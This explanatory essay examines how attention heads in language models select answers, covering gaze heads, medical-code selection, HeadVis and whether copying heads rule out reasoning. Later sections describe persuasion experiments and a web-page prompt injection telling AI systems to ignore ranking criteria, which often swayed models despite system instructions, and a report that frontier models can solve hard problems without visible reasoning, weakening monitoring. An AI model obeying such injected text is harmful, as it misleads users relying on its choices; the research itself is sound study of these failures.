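In a harder version of the task, the model must give the letter inside every star, so after each letter it must choose the next panel. It tracks its progress as a position in the strip, such as "done up to panel 4", and normally takes the next star after that. To find where it makes this choice, Gandikota and colleagues hid the next panel from all the text tokens, starting at different layers. The model skipped to the following star in 72 per cent of cases when they hid the panel from layer 20 onwards, but in only 3 per cent when they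 hid it from layer 25 onwards, so it had already chosen by layer 25.

This choice is spread over layers 20 to 25 rather than made by a small set of heads, but the gaze heads still control whether it reaches the output. When Gandikota and colleagues changed the model's record of its place but held the gaze heads' queries at their original values, the model returned to its original answer in 99.8 per cent of cases. A few heads can therefore have a decisive effect on the answer even when a much larger part of the model makes the choice.

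The model can also read the letter without the gaze heads. When Gandikota and colleagues stopped these heads from attending to the image, the model still answered 88 per cent of the single-letter questions correctly, because tokens between the shape's name and the last token had also read the letter. Blocking both routes left only 2.6 per cent of the answers correct. The detailed circuit comes from tests on simple, artificial images, though parts of it also appeared with photographs and in models with 2 to 32 billion parameters.

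### Choosing among thousands of medical codes

Hospitals label each patient's record with standard diagnosis codes such as N18.9. Saha Roy (2026), in *Characterize Then Distill*, gave the reasoning model Qwen3-14B discharge summaries and a list of 5,651 codes. The model reasons in writing and produces each code one token at a time, so the first letter limits the code to a broad area of medicine and the later characters narrow it further. For each token, Saha Roy measured how far the model scored the token it wrote above the alternatives.

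Eight of the model's 1,600 heads account for much of the choice of first letter. Replacing their outputs with averages removed 62 per cent of the margin. Inserting their outputs into a run on another patient's summary, where the model had written a different letter, restored 67 per cent of the original choice. Forty heads restored 86 per cent, and randomly chosen heads restored almost nothing. The later characters depend on partly different heads. The model's agreement with the human coders was poor, so these figures describe how it chose its codes, whether or not they were correct.

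The heads attend to different parts of the text. Some attend to the lines of the code list that begin with the chosen letter. L39H38, which ranked first for every kind of choice tested, gives most of its attention to the written reasoning. When the model has to distinguish a code from a similar one it mentioned earlier, L30H11 attends to the earlier mention. Blocking that attention removed the head's entire effect. But replacing the earlier code with filler or with an unrelated code had similar effects, so Saha Roy could not show that the head compares the two codes.

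A separate set of heads acts before the model writes the code. Saha Roy cut the reasoning short at various points and made the model name a code immediately. For 36 per cent of the first letters, this located a point in the latest stretch of reasoning from which the model would reliably give the letter it later wrote. That point typically came seven tokens before the letter. The heads that mattered at that point were mostly in the middle layers and attended to the patient's summary. None of the top eight of these heads was among the top eight when the model wrote the code.

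A further test weakens the impression that later heads copy an early choice. Saha Roy disabled the early heads and left the rest of the written reasoning in place. The margin at the code then fell less than a quarter as much as it had when the model was forced to answer early. The later heads can evidently recover the choice from the written text, so they may be repeating some of the selection.

### The same head on other text

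All these studies name heads after their role in one task. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) looked at what individual heads do across a broad range of text. The HeadVis tool, built at the AI company Anthropic, shows where a head attends and breaks down its queries, keys and output into features that people can often interpret.

Earlier work at Anthropic found an "answer selection" head in Claude Haiku 3.5. On multiple-choice questions, its query represents that the model is about to answer, its keys mark the correct option, and its OV circuit copies that option's label. This closely matches the description of a decision head. But when Luger and colleagues looked at the passages where the head was most active, none was a multiple-choice question.

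In the examples Luger and colleagues examined, the head always copied what it attended to. Its QK circuit matched content the model had marked as relevant with a position where the model was about to produce such content. In a dialogue, for example, this could help the model return to the right speaker. The features marking content as relevant differed between kinds of text. The feature for a correct answer was almost perpendicular to the others in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix mapped them close together. The researchers' best guess is that the head has one broad job, of which answering multiple-choice questions is a special case. They looked at only a handful of examples in this detail and do not yet have a description precise enough to test.

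Another head does three unrelated things. Researchers already knew that it helps measure the width of a line of text. It also connects the parts of long words, and the parts of years, which the tokeniser splits into pieces such as "1" and "776". Even the rule for years was hard to guess from examples, because the head responds strongly only to years from 1000 to 1986.

Names such as "decision head" are therefore best read as describing what a head does on certain prompts. Sun and colleagues found the same heads at work in factual questions, web-page selection and questions about social bias. That is more support than most such names have, but in all three tasks the model picks from a short list. L17H24 might do one broader job, as the answer selection head does, or several separate jobs. HeadVis could help to find out which, but it examines one pair of tokens at a time, so it does not capture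 the competition between options that is central to how a decision head works.

This uncertainty matters for anyone who wants to modify such a head. Sun and colleagues made models harder to mislead by correcting the keys, and the side effects they reported were changes to other multiple-choice answers. If the head also helps a model return to the right speaker in a dialogue, the same correction could cause errors there that would not show up on a multiple-choice test.

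## Does copying by these heads show that the model does not reason over content?

Sun and colleagues write that decision heads "route, rather than reason". It is tempting to extend this to the whole model, since an answer that depends on copying heads may seem to involve no reasoning about the options. In full, that argument would be:

1. A few attention heads largely fix the answer.
2. These heads copy the option they attend to.
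3. Copying an option is not weighing the evidence for it.
4. Nothing earlier in the model weighs the evidence either.
5. So the answer does not come from reasoning over content.

Here, a model reasons over content if its answer depends on what the question, the options and any passage mean, and on how well they support each option. A model that picked whichever city the prompt mentioned most often would not be doing this.

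Sun and colleagues provide evidence that, in their setting, a few heads largely determine the answer, and that these heads copy it without weighing the evidence. They neither claim nor test that no earlier part of the model weighs the evidence. Their abstract states only that the heads "do not compute the answer themselves". They add that persuasion need not corrupt a complex internal computation, because redirecting the heads' attention is enough, which leaves open whether such a computation exists. They describe earlier heads as reading persuasive keywords, but this explains only how an argument enters the computation, not everything that determines how an option is rated. They also leave open whether the same heads matter when a model writes freely.

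### From a part to the whole

Without the claim about earlier layers, the argument rests on the fallacy of composition, since a property of one part need not be a property of the whole model. An official who announces an election result by reading a name from a sheet of paper doesn't work out who won, and swapping the sheet would change the name announced. Neither fact tells us whether anyone counted the votes.

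The same point can be put in symbols. Let $x$ be the prompt, $z$ the option the decision head attends to and $y$ the letter the model gives:

$$z = f(x), \qquad y = g(z)$$

The evidence for copying is about $g$, which takes an option and passes on its identity. Any reasoning that leads to the choice would be in $f$. Even if the prompt could affect the letter only through $z$, $f$ could still be anything from counting keywords to calculating carefully.

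Even if every earlier head also copies, the model may still weigh evidence. For example, the three reports about the shop have log-likelihood ratios of 1.39, 0.69 and −1.10. If three heads each copy one of these numbers onto the line for "open", the residual stream adds them up, and the total of 0.98 is the correct log odds. The model has then weighed the reports, though no single head compared them. To rule out weighing, a researcher has to study how the heads' contributions combine.

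The argument would also need to exclude weighing in other places. Many layers follow the decision heads, and other components work alongside them.

### How much the heads decide

Restoring a decision head recovers only part of the probability that the right answer lost, even on the clear switches that Sun and colleagues selected. In their experiment with arguments that never name the wrong option, restoring the head closed 67 per cent of the gap between the clean and persuaded runs in Llama, 73 per cent in Gemma and 57 per cent in OLMo. Each of Qwen's two heads closed about 35 per cent. The rest of the gap must depend at least partly on other components, and some of those might weigh evidence.

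On these prompts, the heads largely but not entirely determine the answer, and Qwen's heads have a far larger effect together than separately. Less confident answers may depend on more heads. But even if the heads determined the answer completely, we would still need to know what made them attend to one option rather than another, so a stronger result would do little to show that the model does not reason over content.

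The claim that the heads copy fits Llama best and the other three models less closely. In OLMo, for example, the part of the head's output outside the three directions that carry the option's identity also has some influence on the choice. On the web-page task, restoring only that part raised the probability of the original choice by 2.2 percentage points, compared with 21 points for restoring the whole output.

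A head could in principle pass on an assessment of the options through such leftovers, but the largest effect of this kind for any decision head on either task is 2.2 points, so any such contribution is small. Sun and colleagues also examined 16 other heads in each model, spread across its depth, and found that their outputs clustered much less clearly by option, so not every head writes the option code. Copying is a good, though not an exact, description of what the decision heads pass on.

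### Choosing what to copy

A decision head's output is only a copy, but its attention could still weigh the options to select what to copy. Similarly, a teacher who photocopies the best of four essays has to judge the essays first.

Sun and colleagues could use the rank-one formula to make a good reply. If each option's line already carries a rating when the head acts, the head can pick the highest rating by comparing them, without processing the options' content.

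This reply depends on how well the formula fits, and the fit is close but not perfect. If the formula is right, the head itself does no weighing, and the argument then depends entirely on how the earlier layers produced the ratings.

### Two models with identical heads

Two hypothetical models are given the same three reports as before and must output whether the shop is open. Two sources, which are right 80 and 67 per cent of the time, report "open", and a third, which is right 75 per cent of the time, reports "closed". The models have identical decision heads, which follow the rank-one formula with $g = 1$. They differ only in how their earlier layers set the routing feature on the lines for "open" and "closed".

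The weighing model adds up the log-likelihood ratios of the reports that support each option, which gives 1.39 + 0.69 = 2.08 for "open" and 1.10 for "closed". The matching model adds 0.98 each time an option's word appears in the reports, which gives 1.96 for "open" and 0.98 for "closed". "Open" leads by 0.98 in both models, so both heads put 73 per cent of their attention on "open" and 27 per cent on "closed".

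If a researcher reverses every report and runs the models again, "closed" leads by 0.98 in both the weighing model and the matching model. Swapping the head's output between the two prompts has the same effect in both models, and so does swapping only its attention. The two heads write the same two-way code, and pushing the routing feature shifts both models' answers equally. The heads receive the same information on these prompts, so no experiment on the heads alone can distinguish the models.

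Changing the prompt in other ways does separate them:

| Change to the original prompt | Lead of "open" in the weighing model | Lead of "open" in the matching model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| The two reports of "open" no longer mention which state the shop is in | −1.10 | −0.98 |
| The source reporting "closed" is right 90 per cent of the time | −0.12 | 0.98 |
| The prompt mentions the word "closed" twice more, in irrelevant remarks | 0.98 | −0.98 |
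| The reports use "serving customers" instead of "open" | 0.98 | −0.98 |

Removing the name of the state from the two reports is a poor test because it makes both models switch to "closed". Without the name, a report contains neither a keyword to match nor any evidence to weigh. This matters because Sun and colleagues located the earlier heads by removing names from arguments in much the same way. A better test changes either the reliability of a source without changing the words, or the wording without changing the evidence.

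A real model might contain both calculations, so a researcher would also want to intervene on its earlier layers. They could run the model on the prompt with the 90 per cent source, save the vectors at the words that give this figure, and insert them into the run on the original prompt. This should lower the lead of "open" by 1.10 in the weighing model and leave it unchanged in the matching model. Replacing the vectors of a neutral word with those of "closed" should lower the lead by 0.98 in the matching model and leave it unchanged in the weighing model.

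The researcher could then change two sources at once. If the model adds up evidence, the lead should change by the sum of their separate effects. Repeating these experiments with the decision head's attention frozen would show how much of the effect on the answer passes through that head.

Looking inside the model is also necessary because correct behaviour can have a trivial cause. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a hypothetical machine, now known as Blockhead, that looks up every reply in an enormous table. With the right table, it would give all the weighing model's answers without adding anything up. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) compare Blockhead with the popular view of language models as matching only superficial patterns. They reply that knowing a model was trained to predict the next token reveals little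 about how it does so, and that researchers have found sophisticated mechanisms as well as simple ones.

### What the earlier layers may be doing

There is good evidence that models evaluate options before they have to answer, mainly from the signal that Wong and colleagues found at the end of each option's line. They knew this signal might only reflect matching words, because the right option in their colour questions repeats a word from the question ("This object is white. What color is this object?"). So they trained their classifier on science questions, where matching words is less likely to be enough. The classifier worked on both kinds of question, which suggests that the signal marks chosen options in general.

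This does not show how the model arrived at the mark. The model may need only a single stored fact to answer a science question, and retrieving a fact is different from weighing several pieces of evidence. It also did not need to weigh evidence on the bias questions where decision heads passed on justified changes of answer, because one added statement settled each question. In the circuit that *A Implies B* describes for logic problems, however, earlier heads find the relevant rule and then the fact that satisfies it. Late heads can therefore select an answer after a structured search over content, although that search does not involve weighing conflicting evidence either.

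The evidence that models do not weigh items before these heads copy an answer comes mainly from tasks that require this weighing, including Xue and colleagues' letter counting, the conflicting reports given to Pythia, and the proposed answers that Kawada and Kellis gave their models. The poor results make it doubtful that small models weigh many items well in a single step. But the results do not show that the models never combine two or three items, and none comes from the four models in which Sun and colleagues found decision heads.

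The claim that no earlier layer weighs the evidence is therefore unproven. Earlier layers very probably do evaluate the options in some way, but it is not known whether those in the four models combine pieces of evidence according to their reliability.

Small models may also be a poor guide to the strongest ones. A December 2026 report for the UK AI Security Institute, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, concludes that many of the properties that let people monitor AI models are weakening, partly because frontier models can increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), the institute found that, without written steps, GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems that take strong competition students about 40 minutes. Earlier models could only solve problems that take those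 students up to about 6 minutes. An OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), links better reasoning without written steps to better text prediction and to some changes in model architecture.

If a model solves such a problem without writing out any steps, it must do the computation in its layers. This makes it harder to argue that transformers can only copy before they answer. But maths problems do not usually require weighing unreliable sources, and the finding does not show which components did the computation.

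### When a bad argument wins

A sceptic can make a stronger case from the persuasion experiments. The models answered the questions correctly without the argument, so they had the knowledge they needed. They still often switched answers when given the argument, even though the system instruction included the sentence "The user's arguments and confidence must not determine your answer."

Sun and colleagues examined 1,275 cases in which the model clearly switched to the option an argument supported. In about 68 per cent of them, replacing the option's name with a generic phrase, such as "a person" for Christopher Columbus, made the argument fail. This suggests a pathway that responds to keywords and overrides the model's knowledge.

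However, a careful reader would also respond to this change, because saying that a person was a skilled navigator does not favour Columbus over Magellan and so gives no reason to abandon the right answer. The procedure also slightly exaggerates the effect, because the researchers could try several generic phrases and kept the first that worked. The arguments that used descriptions instead of names are a better test, and their partial success suggests that the models respond both to names and to what the names refer to.

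The kind of argument may also matter. In the test set for the key correction, appeals to logic lowered accuracy more than appeals to credibility or emotion in all four models. Before the correction, Llama answered 41 per cent of questions correctly with logical appeals, 61 per cent with appeals to credibility and 59 per cent with appeals to emotion. All three would affect a model that only counted names equally, unless the logical appeals used the names more often. The differences were much smaller in Gemma and Qwen, and the test set was small, so this is only weak evidence that the models respond to content.

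The web-page task may be the sceptic's best example. The added text contained an instruction for AI systems to ignore the ranking criteria and a claim that its page was the most authoritative and useful result, but no information relevant to the search query. The system instruction prohibited the models from following such requests in documents. A sound assessment would give the added text almost no weight, yet adding it often changed the models' choices.

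But keyword matching does not fully explain this either. The added text never gave the letter of its own page, referring only to "the webpage containing this instruction". To choose that page, a model had to connect the text with the document that contained it and then with the matching option. It must have processed some of the prompt's structure, even though it gave far too much weight to a worthless claim.

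### Being misdirected and never integrating

A compass next to a magnet points the wrong way because its needle follows the sum of the magnet's field and the earth's, and the magnet's field is stronger up close. The wrong reading shows that something can misdirect the compass, but not that the needle doesn't respond to the earth's field.

A model could fail in the same way, as Kawada and Kellis's formula shows. If $s$ is the right answer's lead in logits before the argument, $w$ the weight of that earlier view and $t$ the argument's push towards a wrong answer, the lead becomes

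$$L = ws - t$$

Suppose $w = 1$ and $t = 4$. The argument succeeds if $s = 3$, because the lead falls to $3 - 4 = -1$, but fails if $s = 6$, because a lead of $6 - 4 = 2$ remains. The model adds the two influences in both cases, so a successful argument shows only that $t$ was larger than $ws$.

A model that never combined its own knowledge with the argument would have a $w$ of zero whenever an argument was present, so an argument of fixed strength should succeed equally often regardless of the right answer's initial lead. If the model instead adds the two influences together, the argument should succeed less often when that lead is larger.

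The weights that Kawada and Kellis measured on arithmetic problems were too low but above zero, so the models' own views still influenced their answers. Many arguments failed in the persuasion experiments, which could be because stored knowledge counteracted them. But arguments also differ in strength, so the failures alone do not show that $w$ is above zero. Sun and colleagues could test this with their existing prompts by checking how each argument's success rate varies with the right answer's lead in the clean run.

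A weight above zero would still be a low standard for reasoning. A good argument should also shift the model's answer more than a bad one. If $t$ depended only on how often the passage named an option, the model would integrate its own knowledge with a crude signal, but it would not assess the argument's content. To tell these cases apart, an experiment has to vary the quality of an argument while keeping its length and its mentions of each option the same.

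### What a mechanism shows about understanding

According to Beckmann and Queloz, one language model can contain both shallow shortcuts and mechanisms that connect ideas more generally. They therefore recommend asking which of these is at work in a given task, rather than whether language models as a class understand. The matching and weighing models might then describe two parts of the same system, and the answer could depend mostly on matching for one prompt and on weighing for another.

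Beckmann and Queloz take understanding to be a grasp of connections and distinguish three kinds. Conceptual understanding connects different descriptions of the same thing. Understanding the state of the world connects things through particular facts, such as the fact that Michael Jordan is a basketball player. Principled understanding connects many facts through a general rule. None of these is the same as weighing evidence, and they also distinguish understanding from abstract, general reasoning. A model that recognised Herodotus from the phrase "the Father of History" would show some conceptual understanding, but it might still accept a bad argument about him.

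Their discussion is more directly useful for the routing feature. They ask what it would take for a direction inside a model to represent something. One of their examples is a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature is sensitive to the bridge because it responds to images of it and to descriptions of it in several languages, and it is specific because it responds most strongly only to that bridge. When researchers tested its causal role by fixing its activation at ten times the usual maximum, the model described its own physical form as the bridge.

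Pushing the routing feature changes the answer, so the feature clearly has a causal role. It is less certain that the feature responds specifically to support for an option, because the persuasion experiments do not separate support from mere discussion.

A mistake does not prove that a representation is missing, as the bridge example also shows. The model's claim to be a bridge was absurd, but the intervention helped establish that the feature represented the bridge. Likewise, a persuasive passage could raise the wrong option's routing feature even if that feature normally marks the right option.

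Whether that counts as an error depends on the routing feature's function. Beckmann and Queloz discuss the view that training gives internal states their functions by selecting them for their effects, much as evolution gives a heart the function of pumping blood. If training selected the routing feature because it marks right answers, then it misrepresents Sydney as the right answer when an argument makes the model choose that option. But if training selected it because it marks whichever option the context supports, it may be working normally when it points to Sydney, and the failure is that nothing else in the model discounts a misleading context. The decision head would copy Sydney in the same way in both cases.
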